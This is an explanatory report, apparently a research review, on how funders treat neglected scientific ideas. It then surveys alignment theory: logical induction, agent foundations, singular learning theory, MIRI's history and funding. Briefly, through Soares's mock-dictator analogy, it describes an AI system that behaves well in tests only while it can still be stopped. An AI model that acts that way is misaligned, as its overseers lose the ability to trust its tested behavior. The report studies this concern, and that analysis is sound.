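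British officials are more enthusiastic about distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. In a British trial it was 53 to 65 percent faster than the usual process, and the government plans to extend it to all the country's public research councils, according to the Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*. It makes adding reviewers easier, which should reduce the role of chance, but it would not help an idea that most scientists in the field dislike.

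### Funding people for longer

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports scientists rather than projects, gives them years to change direction, and tolerates early failure. In a 2011 study, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its scientists with a matched group on NIH grants. They estimated that Howard Hughes support roughly doubled the number of papers a scientist published in the most cited 1 percent. It also led to more flops, as one would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks. A 2023 essay for the Brookings Institution cites the study as evidence of NIH's caution.

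Haining Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work. But the Howard Hughes institute did not choose its scientists at random, and its selectors may have spotted promise that the matching, which relied on past records, missed. Its awards also bring more money and prestige, so the study can't show that patience made the difference. And the institute picks people who are already very successful. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research backed Geoffrey Hinton on a similar principle, but neither funder would likely have chosen Karikó in 1995, the year she was demoted.

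### When a leading scientist dies

Some unusual work never reaches a reviewer because nobody proposes it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen found signs of this in a 2019 study of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while non-collaborators published about 8 percent more. Many of these non-collaborators were new to the field. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

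Few of the dead scientists had been editing journals or sitting on grant committees, so they can't have been blocking many rivals directly. It seems more likely that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. The study covers only stars in the life sciences, and the 8 percent rise is modest. Still, the study suggests that fairer grant review would recover only some of the missing work.

### New, wrong or both?

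Only Boudreau and colleagues' experiment directly estimates the penalty for novelty on a scoring scale. The estimate ranges from a tenth of a standard deviation to a full one, depending on the adjustments, and even the larger figure is the gap between the least and most novel proposals. For an ordinary project with one new idea, the choice of reviewers probably matters more than any bias against novelty. A proposal to start a new research program is more likely to be in the most novel fifth, where the penalty is concentrated.

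Unusual projects deserve some of the penalty reviewers give them. They fail more often, so lower average scores may be accurate. But many reviewers seem to mistake a low chance of success for low value, when the same projects are also more likely to produce exceptional results. The Brookings essay describes complaints that NIH reviewers put too much weight on feasibility and expect applicants to already have preliminary findings. This standard penalizes new ideas as well as bad ones, because both seldom have such findings.

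Nobody knows how the penalty divides between them. To find out, an agency would have to fund a random sample of the unusual proposals that its reviewers scored badly and follow them for ten years or more. Lotteries don't do this because they exclude low-scoring proposals, and a golden ticket allows funding for only those that at least one reviewer loved.

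## How often is neglected work right, and how much should be spent on it?

Nobody knows how often neglected research programs turn out to be right, because nobody has kept a list of the ones that failed. The closest data are on individual papers. Of the medical papers that hardly anyone cited in their first five years, about one in 800 became well cited in the next five. Programs with a small chance of success can still be worth funding, especially if a cheap first test would expose most of the failures. The case for funding them is much weaker if their results are likely to come too late to be useful.

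### Why the famous cases give no rate

The success rate of neglected research programs is the number that were right divided by the number that people tried. We know some of the programs that were right, but almost nothing about how many were tried. Suppose that ten neglected programs of the twentieth century turned out to be right. The success rate would be one in five if there were 50 neglected programs in all and one in a thousand if there were 10,000, and we could not tell which from the stories of the ten.

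Adding cold fusion and parapsychology to the list doesn't fix this survivorship bias, because they are famous too. To measure how often neglected programs turn out to be right, someone would have to list them before knowing the outcomes and then wait several decades. Databases of scientific papers come closest to such a list, since they include papers that nobody ever cited.

### Sleeping beauties

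A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes almost uncited for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. Anthony van Raan, who studies citations at Leiden University, introduced the term in 2004. Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexes, had written about such papers in 1980, but *Forsaking your own* (2025) finds that his article was itself a sleeping beauty until about 2007. Three-quarters of its citations since 2004 come from papers that also cite van Raan, so van Raan's work probably led to its modest revival.

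Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for the pattern in 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then measured how far the real citations fell below the line. If ℓₜ is the height of the line when the paper is t years old, and cₜ is the number of citations it received that year, its "beauty coefficient" is

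B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

summed over every year up to the best one. A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20, scores 90. If the 20 citations came in the fifth year, it would score 40. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, so any count of them depends on where the researcher draws the line.

Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*, come closest to measuring how often neglected papers are later recognized, because they also counted the papers that never were. They started with medical papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged no more than one citation a year for five years. Over the next five years, 5,247 of these averaged at least five citations a year and 4,281,407 did not. Including papers that were neglected for up to twenty years roughly doubles the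 number that were later recognized.

A neglected paper's chance of attracting attention falls quickly as the years pass. Among papers published between 1998 and 2002, 1,568 began to attract attention after five years, but only 194 did after ten.

A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, required a paper's citations to stay far below its field's average for roughly a decade and then rise well above it. Only 315 of 5.4 million papers qualified, or about one in 17,000, though the 5.4 million includes papers that were never ignored.

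None of these figures measures the chance that a neglected program is right, because citations measure use. A paper can go largely uncited for decades even if nobody disputes it. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data, ranks sixth on Ke and colleagues' list. Its citations didn't surge until 2002, but its mathematics had been correct all along. Papers can also become widely cited without being right. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics was incomplete, and citations to their paper rose sharply in the 1990s, although experiments had by then gone against the kind of theory they hoped for.

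The rate for research programs could be higher than one in 800, because most ignored papers are routine and contain no important claims. It could also be lower, because five citations a year is a far easier standard to meet than vindication. Still, the figure shows that being ignored is, by itself, very weak evidence of hidden merit.

### A thousand neglected programs

There are no real figures for programs, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose 20 of 1,000 neglected programs are right. A funder who picks one at random has a 2 percent chance of picking a right one.

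Suppose the funder looks for a sign of promise, such as results that improve as the program's tools improve. How much this helps depends on how common the sign is among both right and wrong programs.

| How common the sign is | Right programs with it | Wrong programs with it | Chance that a program with it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of right programs, 10% of wrong ones | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 60% of right programs, 40% of wrong ones | 12 | 392 | 3% |
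| 90% of both | 18 | 882 | 2% |

A program with the sign in the top row is seven times as likely to be right. But six out of seven programs with that sign are still wrong, because there were so many wrong programs to begin with. The weaker sign in the middle row barely raises the chance that a program is right.

The bottom row shows the effect of the argument that "they laughed at neural networks too." If critics ridicule nearly all neglected programs, ridicule leaves a program's chance of being right at 2 percent. If they ridicule 95 percent of the wrong programs and only 80 percent of the right ones, ridicule is slight evidence against a program, and the chance drops to 1.7 percent. Supporters who use the comparison have to name something that neural networks had and most failures lacked. By the late 1990s, for example, neural networks were reading millions of bank checks a day, and cold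 fusion has never had a demonstration like that.

The signs that researchers have measured in papers are closer to the middle row than the top one. *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classed 59 percent of physics papers recognized after a long delay as novel, compared with 38 percent of those recognized at once. In the invented example, a sign with those proportions would raise the chance from 2 percent to 3 percent. Even that may overstate the increase, because a funder needs to compare the delayed papers with papers that nobody ever recognized, and those may be just as novel.

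*Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (2022) reports that the most interdisciplinary tenth of papers from the 1970s were 25 percent more likely to become sleeping beauties than the least interdisciplinary tenth. An advantage of that size would raise the number of right programs in 1,000 from 20 to 25. Bornmann and colleagues compared late successes with early ones and with ordinary papers on features such as length, and concluded that delayed recognition looks unpredictable.

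### Dividing researchers between two approaches

A field can have good reason to put some people on an approach that will probably fail. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. They all agree that one method is more likely to work, so each of them sensibly chooses it. But only the other method can find the structure, so the problem remains unsolved.

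Kitcher's model assumes that each extra person on a method adds less than the one before. If n people use a method, their chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance the method would have with unlimited people, and k sets how quickly extra people bring it closer to that limit. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up.

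Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, a likely one with p = 60 percent and an unlikely one with p = 10 percent, and that k = 0.05 for both.

| Researchers on the likely and unlikely approaches | Likely approach succeeds | Unlikely approach succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| 68 and 32 | 58.0% | 8.0% | 66.0% |
| 50 and 50 | 55.1% | 9.2% | 64.3% |

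The best split is 68 people on the likely approach and 32 on the other, even though the likely approach is six times as promising. Because the likely approach was already crowded, moving 32 people away from it lowers the chance of success there by only 1.6 percentage points, while their work on the other approach raises the chance of success there by 8 points. In a field of only 20 people, the best split under the same formula is to have everyone work on the likely approach, because it isn't crowded yet.

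Kitcher also considers approaches that need a critical mass, where progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join, and then levels off. If such an approach needs 40 people to reach its full chance of success, four people give it less than 3 percent of that chance. A funder who gives every unpopular idea a token grant could therefore get very little from any of them.

Kitcher argues that ambition can lead researchers to spread out by themselves, since someone who joins a less crowded approach shares the prize with fewer rivals. This works if a few people can make real progress on that approach, but not in the example above. There, the first person to leave the likely approach would have a 0.49 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 0.60 percent for staying, so someone would have to pay people to switch.

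The philosophers Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg object that slightly weakening two of the model's key assumptions makes it behave quite differently, according to a project summary also titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Kitcher admits that he idealizes when he supposes that scientists know each method's chances. The exact split of 68 to 32 therefore shouldn't guide budgets. But the case for some division depends only on diminishing returns, which are plausible in a large field where everyone is trying much the same thing.

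### Can scientists share results too quickly?

A field that starts out divided may still settle on one approach too early. Kevin Zollman's *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007) simulates how this could happen. The model could describe doctors choosing between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works either slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor starts with a random opinion of the new drug and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better. The doctors then revise their opinions using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and repeat the process. If they all choose the old drug, they stop learning about the new one.

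In the simulations the new drug was better, but it worked only 50.1 percent of the time, so it would look worse than the old drug in about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 patients. If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to give up at once. If each doctor hears from only two neighbors, someone is more likely to keep using the new drug long enough to find out it is better. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were slower but more often right.

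*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with different numbers and found that this benefit appears only when the problem is very hard. With ten doctors, it shrinks to less than two percentage points if the new drug works 51 percent of the time, and disappears at 52.5 percent. It also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1 percent, the sparsely connected group was right 100 percent of the time and took 1,977 rounds on average, while the fully connected group was right 99.12 percent of the time and took 20.

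The historical evidence is thin too. Zollman later used Eddy Palmer's misleading 1954 study of stomach bacteria as his example, but most researchers had dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers before it appeared. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better case will be easy to find. They point out that when a mistaken result circulates widely, more people can also notice the mistake.

Rosenstock and colleagues seem right that hiding data is a poor remedy. They suggest that a field demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or rely on stubborn researchers who keep testing the unpopular option while still seeing everyone's results. A funder can support the second approach by paying a few people to continue. Zollman's broader point, that a field benefits from some temporary disagreement, held up in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss.

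### Paying in stages

Staged funding means paying for a small part of a program first and deciding about the rest after seeing the results. The first stage can produce evidence of the program's promise, so the funder doesn't have to hope that such evidence already exists.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 invented programs are right. If each program costs $10 million to complete and a right one is worth $300 million, funding them all would cost $10 billion and return $6 billion. The funder could instead spend $500,000 on a first test of each program, then spend the remaining $9.5 million only on each one that passes.

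| Plan | Right programs completed | Total cost | Total value | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | 20 | $10 billion | $6 billion | −$4 billion |
| Good test (80% of right programs pass, 10% of wrong ones) | 16 | $1.6 billion | $4.8 billion | +$3.2 billion |
| Poor test (60% of right programs pass, 40% of wrong ones) | 12 | $4.3 billion | $3.6 billion | −$0.7 billion |

The good test turns a large loss into a large gain, even though it rejects four right programs and most programs that pass it go on to fail. With the poor test, the funder pays for so many failures that the plan loses money.

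Staging also makes it less important to know the true success rate. With the good test, the staged plan breaks even when about 6 programs in 1,000 are right, while funding everything requires about 33. A funder who can't tell whether the rate is 1 percent or 5 percent can still decide to pay for the first stage.

Some programs have a cheap and informative test, such as the small trial John Lykoudis wanted for his ulcer drug. Others, such as continental drift in 1930, have none, because no small grant could have shown whether continents move. Before the first stage begins, a funder should also write down what counts as passing, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results.

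### What a deadline does

Some research is useful only if it arrives by a certain date. In that case the funder has to multiply two chances:

chance of useful success = chance the program is right × chance it finishes in time, if it is right

In the invented example, a program that has passed the good test has a 14 percent chance of being right. With no deadline, finishing it has an expected value of about $42 million, well above the remaining cost of $9.5 million. If there is a deadline and the program has only a 20 percent chance of meeting it, the program is still as likely to be right, but the chance of useful success drops to 2.8 percent. The expected value then falls to $8.4 million, which is less than the remaining cost, so the funder should stop.

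A deadline can also change which program looks best. One with a 30 percent chance of being right and a 10 percent chance of finishing in time has a 3 percent chance of useful success. Another, with chances of 10 percent and 50 percent, has a 5 percent chance. Kitcher's model leaves this out because it assumes the ratio between the two methods' chances is the same over any period.

The record suggests that neglected work is usually slow to gain recognition. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* reports average gaps of 16 to 28 years between a neglected paper (a "sleeping beauty") and the later paper that drew attention to it. These averages are about half the period the data covers, so data from a longer period might show longer gaps. A strict ten-year deadline would have ruled out continental drift, neural networks and the mRNA vaccines.

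Uncertainty about the deadline can improve a slow program's odds. Suppose the program with a 20 percent chance of finishing within ten years has a 70 percent chance of finishing within thirty, and the funder thinks the two deadlines are equally likely. The program then has a 45 percent chance of finishing in time, and its expected value rises to about $19 million, enough to justify the remaining cost.

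## What is alignment theory, and what has it produced?

Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual branch of AI alignment. It has produced some good mathematics, including a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved statements, but no method that engineers can use to show that a very capable system is safe. In 2025, about 2 percent of the people at technical AI safety organizations worked on it. A large grant in 2026 improved its prospects, though that money also pays for experiments.

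### Why theorists don't trust tests alone

Alignment theorists want to know whether an AI system that behaves well in today's tests would still behave well if it were far more capable and had options that no test could safely offer it. Nate Soares is a longtime leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit that did most to start the field. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he compares the problem to choosing a dictator. You could make Bob the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up or deny him the job, so you would learn little from his good behavior about what he would do with an army.

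The statistics of testing have the same limit. If a system passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries, but only in situations like the ones tested. RESI, a new institute founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, likewise argues that testing can find failures but can't establish that important kinds of failure are absent.

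Soares admits that a theory can also break down in new conditions. Newton's laws made accurate predictions for two centuries, but they would misdirect a spacecraft traveling near the speed of light. He therefore wants a theory of how AI systems think that is good enough to work on the first attempt that matters, and he doubts anyone is close to one.

A commenter on Soares's essay objected that technology rarely develops this way. The Wright brothers learned to steer by building better and better gliders, and when the published aerodynamics turned out to be wrong, they collected their own data. This is a good argument against finishing the theory before building anything. But the Wrights could crash a glider and try again, whereas Soares worries about a failure nobody could recover from. If AI systems fail in small, survivable ways before they fail in large ones, the case for theory is much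 weaker.

### Agent foundations and prosaic alignment

Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that studies how idealized agents reason, make decisions and model a world that contains them. Its researchers hope to help engineers predict how AI will behave in conditions nobody has seen yet, as physics does for bridges.

Prosaic alignment is research on aligning AI systems built with current machine-learning methods, without assuming a new theory of intelligence. The researcher Paul Christiano introduced the idea in November 2016. He gave at least a 10 percent chance that people would build an AI as capable as a human without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Nobody knew how to align such a system, and Christiano argued that waiting for it would not help much, because the missing ideas were about alignment and researchers could already look for them.

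Some people at MIRI thought that aligning such a system was probably impossible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for this, and that strong evidence of impossibility would be valuable because it would give developers a reason to hold back.

"Prosaic" describes the AI, so prosaic alignment research can still be highly mathematical. Two of the theoretical programs below, singular learning theory and heuristic arguments, study ordinary neural networks, so prosaic and theoretical research overlap.

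### Logical induction

The best-known theorem in agent foundations concerns uncertainty about mathematics. An agent that reasons about a computer program, including its own, often can't run it to the end and has to guess what the program will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to make such guesses well.

Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about a mathematical fact that the reasoner hasn't yet calculated. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In logic, any statement implies every true mathematical statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfectly consistent reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

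Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. Each day a slow process adds newly proved theorems to a list, the market sets its prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is any strategy whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

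A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 100.

| Day | Spent so far | Least the shares could be worth | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | $49.50 | $0 | −$49.50 |
| 100 | $50 | $100 | +$50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | +$500 |

The trader never risks more than about $50, but its profit grows forever. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, so this price has to climb toward $1 in any logical inductor.

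By the same reasoning, market prices must reflect patterns before anyone proves them. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input but takes longer and longer to run. Running it on input n proves the statement "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2". A trader could buy a share in the latest statement whenever it costs less than 90 cents, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat. The trader would never have more than 90 cents at stake and would make at least 10 cents each time. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, the trader's profit would have no limit, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. So the price must eventually stay above 90 cents for every new statement, and by the same argument above 99 cents, however long the program takes to run.

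When there is no pattern to find, the prices settle on the right odds. For example, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Statements about the market itself are harder. One example is a statement that is true only if its own price is below 50 cents. If traders bought it at 49 cents and sold it at 50, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm for building a logical inductor relies on the same fact. It combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and searches for prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain.

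Garrabrant and colleagues also listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They proved that ten more follow from those two, which is good evidence that the definition captures something real. No algorithm could have all 17, because some of the other five conflict with these twelve.

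They also called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses computing time inefficiently and has no way to select the questions worth working on. Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that might be are poor. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents logical induction as a "partial solution".

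### Five other programs

**Embedded agency** starts from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Standard decision theories treat the agent as separate from that world, like someone playing a video game. Suppose a program has to choose between $5 and $10 and can prove from its own code that it will take the $5. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is then logically true, because a false premise implies anything, and a badly designed program might use it to justify taking the $5. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski set out this family of problems in 2018. Logical induction is the strongest result on the reasoning part, but it doesn't settle how an agent should think about choices it won't make. Most of the work of MIRI's former theorists still follows this research program.

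**Infra-Bayesianism**, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, deals with worlds too complicated for an agent to describe fully. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case. If a coin's chance of heads could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, a bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents to this agent, so it would rather have 45 cents for certain. The main results are limits on how much such an agent loses while it learns, even if none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. About three people were working on Kosoy's broader program in 2025.

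**Natural abstractions** is John Wentworth's hypothesis that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts, because the structure of the world makes some summaries useful to everyone. If it is true, an AI system probably has concepts that we could recognize and point to. Wentworth and David Lorell have proved a version of this under strict conditions. In 2,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, for example, the bias explains why the first thousand flips resemble the second thousand, and an observer can estimate it from either half. The theorem is roughly that any other variable that explains the resemblance must contain the same information about the bias. It applies to observers who make the same predictions, and nobody has shown that concepts such as human well-being meet its conditions.

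**Singular learning theory** comes from the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe. It studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights do the same thing. Watanabe showed that after n examples, an idealized learner favors the kind of solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average error and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 5, and a complicated one has L = 0.49 and λ = 50. The learner favors the simple one up to about 49,000 examples and then switches to the other. Alignment researchers hope to detect such switches in real networks before the new behavior causes harm. They have measured λ in small language models and found that it changes in stages as the models acquire new skills. But the formula describes an idealized learner, and engineers train networks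 differently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that 10 to 50 people work in this area, which it classes as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems.

**Heuristic arguments** are meant to estimate how often a network will do something too rare to show up in tests. Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed them in 2022. If two conditions each hold for 1 percent of inputs, a first estimate is that both hold for 0.01 percent. Learning that the first condition causes the second raises the estimate to 1 percent. ARC wants an algorithm that makes and revises these estimates for a whole network, but it has no general one yet. In 2024 its researchers estimated the chances of very rare outputs in small language models more accurately than plain sampling could. But their most accurate method, which searched for inputs that produce the rare output,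 was further from ARC's original idea than the other method they tested.

### MIRI's rise and its 2024 turn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. According to its strategy update, MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, then moved its main effort in 2017 to a new program that needed more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new program had "largely failed".

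After several years of looking for alternatives, MIRI announced in early 2024 that its priorities were now policy and public communication. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development (MIRI, *April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). The agent foundations team left that June. MIRI (2024) praised the team's "stellar work", but said Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored it, no longer expected such research to produce significant results soon enough. They had changed their minds about how much time was left, but the announcement did not call the research mistaken.

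The theorists had trouble finding new support. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had no grant yet. MIRI itself had enough in reserve at the end of the year for about two more years.

### Who works on theory, and who pays?

The best headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists about 600 full-time workers at technical AI safety organizations. Few of them were at organizations devoted to theory.

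| Organization | Field, as the analysis classes it | Full-time workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail Research | Agent foundations | 5 |
| CORAL (Kosoy's group) | Agent foundations | 2 |
| Orthogonal | Agent foundations | 1 |
| ARC | Theoretical AI safety | 4 |
| Timaeus (singular learning theory) | Interpretability | 8 |

The first four add up to 12 people, or 2 percent of the total, and adding Timaeus brings the share to about 3 percent. The true number of theorists is higher, because the analysis counts staff at known organizations and so leaves out many academics and people working alone, including several former MIRI theorists. Its figures for individual groups are also rough. A member of one university center said the analysis listed 10 people there when the real number was about 18.

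Nobody seems to have published a figure for total spending on alignment theory. Funders report grants for alignment as a whole, or for organizations that do several kinds of research. For example, the Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million from funders including OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications and chose 60 projects in its first round, but those projects cover alignment in general, not just theory.

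The largest known sum went to Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker and its only funder so far, will give it $108 million, plus $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. Resolution will spend the money on theory and experiments, "all of which could fail", and on using AI to automate research. It had already recruited people from Timaeus and the British institute's alignment team while it was called Sequent.

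Five theorists have since formed an agent foundations team there, as Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni are working on concepts, trust between agents and the foundations of game theory. Theory is still a small field, but after this grant it is hard to call its best-known researchers unfunded, though they depend heavily on one grantmaker.

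### What theorists think of their own progress

MIRI says in its strategy update that alignment researchers have made little progress compared with what the problem requires, "including at MIRI". It also says that most of the field either works on questions that miss the main difficulties or assumes those difficulties away. One MIRI researcher disagreed with the change of direction and wanted MIRI to keep investing in research, partly to develop theory that regulators could use.

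A MIRI employee, speaking personally during the 2025 fundraiser, judged the agent foundations team more favorably, calling it "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee said that a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. Changing how researchers discuss agency is an achievement, but a much weaker one than producing a method that makes an AI system safer.

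The people who stayed with theory don't claim to have such a method. Gillen thinks the team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. Gillen's reasons for continuing are that the knowledge will still be needed if there is more time, and that the questions are interesting in their own right. Other alignment researchers complain that much of the theory makes no predictions that can be checked before very powerful AI exists. This complaint is unfair to logical induction, whose mathematics anyone can check, but a correct proof doesn't show that the theorem will matter for the systems people build.

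## Which past cases does alignment theory resemble?

Alignment theory most resembles mathematics that has no application yet. Roger Penrose's non-repeating tiles had none in 1980, a few years before physicists needed them. Rudolf Carnap's logic of evidence also lacked one, and it moved away from the question it was meant to answer. The more popular comparisons, with neural networks, mRNA and cold fusion, each fail in an important respect. AI systems that prove theorems may now help alignment theorists, though so far there is more evidence of this in one branch of the field than in the others.

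### Neural networks

Like neural networks in the 1970s, alignment theory has only a few scattered researchers and a much larger rival. That rival, prosaic alignment, also has the backing of the companies that build AI. Some alignment researchers say slow progress is to be expected, since until recently fewer than a hundred people worked on any kind of alignment. Others reply that newcomers have formed many new groups but started hardly any new lines of research.

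The comparison with the perceptron does not extend to demonstrations. The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to do anything useful that a doubter could watch, whereas a simulated perceptron could be seen telling left from right as early as 1958.

The comparison with neural networks is also awkward because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment theory, was a critic of them. In 2008 he complained that people were still marketing neural networks as a revolutionary idea after thirty years without real AI. When an admirer said it was wonderful that networks solve problems without anyone knowing how, he answered that not knowing was bad. He compared the approach to building a flying machine while knowing only that birds somehow fly.

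Yudkowsky's flying machine comparison is about whether neural networks would work at all, and he was wrong about that. The Montgolfier brothers' balloon flew even though they thought smoke, rather than hot air, lifted it. Yudkowsky's defenders read the comparison as a warning about safety and as an attack on the weak argument that networks must work because they look like brains. He did say that thirty years of failure proved nothing by itself.

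This is evidence that theorists underestimate what engineers can do without a theory. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because someone who thinks smoke lifts balloons can still build one but will have trouble predicting when it will come down.

### mRNA

The post addressed to alignment researchers includes Katalin Karikó among its eight ridiculed scientists. The best version of this comparison rests on the obstacles to her work more than on the ridicule. In the 1990s, a specialist could list the three obstacles to turning mRNA into a medicine. Experiments could show when each one was gone, and removing one left fewer to deal with.

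Some theorists can produce a list like this. The Alignment Research Center, for example, can score each attempt at estimating rare behavior by comparing the estimates with how small networks behave.

Alignment theory as a whole faces several obstacles that no single discovery could remove. Nate Soares names three in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. First, anyone who understands an AI system well enough to aim it will also see how to make it more capable, and probably sooner. Second, officials won't be able to tell real solutions from fake ones without a mature science to consult. Third, the theory has to work the first time it matters. By Soares's account, progress in understanding AI makes the first obstacle more dangerous. By contrast, when Karikó and Drew Weissman dealt with the immune reaction, they didn't make it harder to get mRNA into cells.

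Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can solve alignment. In an August 2026 debate, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning AI much smarter than people is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution, the nonprofit that received the large grant in 2026, signaled strong disagreement. The mRNA case differs in that doubters and supporters at least agreed on what the molecule had to do.

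### Cold fusion and parapsychology

Alignment theory starts to look like parapsychology if critics are right that much of it makes no checkable predictions yet. Both are small fields with devoted researchers and few results that outsiders can use.

Alignment theorists have a good answer to the comparison with cold fusion and psi. The evidence for those effects faded as experimenters tightened their controls, but a correct proof holds whether a skeptic or a believer checks it. The proof of logical induction, for example, is as strong now as it was in 2016.

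A proof can't show that its theorem matters, though, and Carnap's papers about balls in urns illustrate this danger better than parapsychology does. Theorists who study idealized agents also risk proving theorems that don't matter, since engineers build neural networks, which may not resemble those agents. But in 1980 a reviewer could have said much the same about Penrose's tiles, which nobody had designed to describe an alloy. A funder could not have told from the mathematics alone whether Carnap's work or Penrose's would turn out to be useful.

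RESI, whose founders include cryptographers, compares AI safety to cryptography, a more encouraging precedent. Cryptographers turned the vague idea of secrecy into exact definitions, then built mechanisms that provably meet them under stated assumptions. RESI expects definitions and mechanisms for AI safety to develop together in the same way. A new protocol may lead researchers to the right concept, and an impossibility proof may show that they need to restate the problem.

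Cryptographers had one large advantage over alignment theorists, which is that they could define secrecy by what an eavesdropper with limited computing power can work out from a message, without describing the eavesdropper's goals. Alignment theorists have to say what it means for a system to have a goal and for that goal to be the one people intended, and they have no agreed definition of either.

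### Scoring theory and its rival

The table applies Lakatos's test to both sides. For agent foundations, where theorems take the place of predictions, it counts consequences that the researchers did not build into their definitions. All scores are for December 2026.

| Program | New claim that outsiders can check | Did it hold? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent foundations** | Ten desirable properties follow from a definition designed to have two others | Yes, as mathematics | Progressive as mathematics in 2016; no practical use yet |
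| **Singular learning theory** | A measure of complexity changes in stages as a network learns | Yes, in small language models | Progressive on a small scale |
| **Heuristic arguments** | Estimates of very rare outputs can beat plain sampling | Yes, in small language models, but the best method strayed from the original idea | Mixed |
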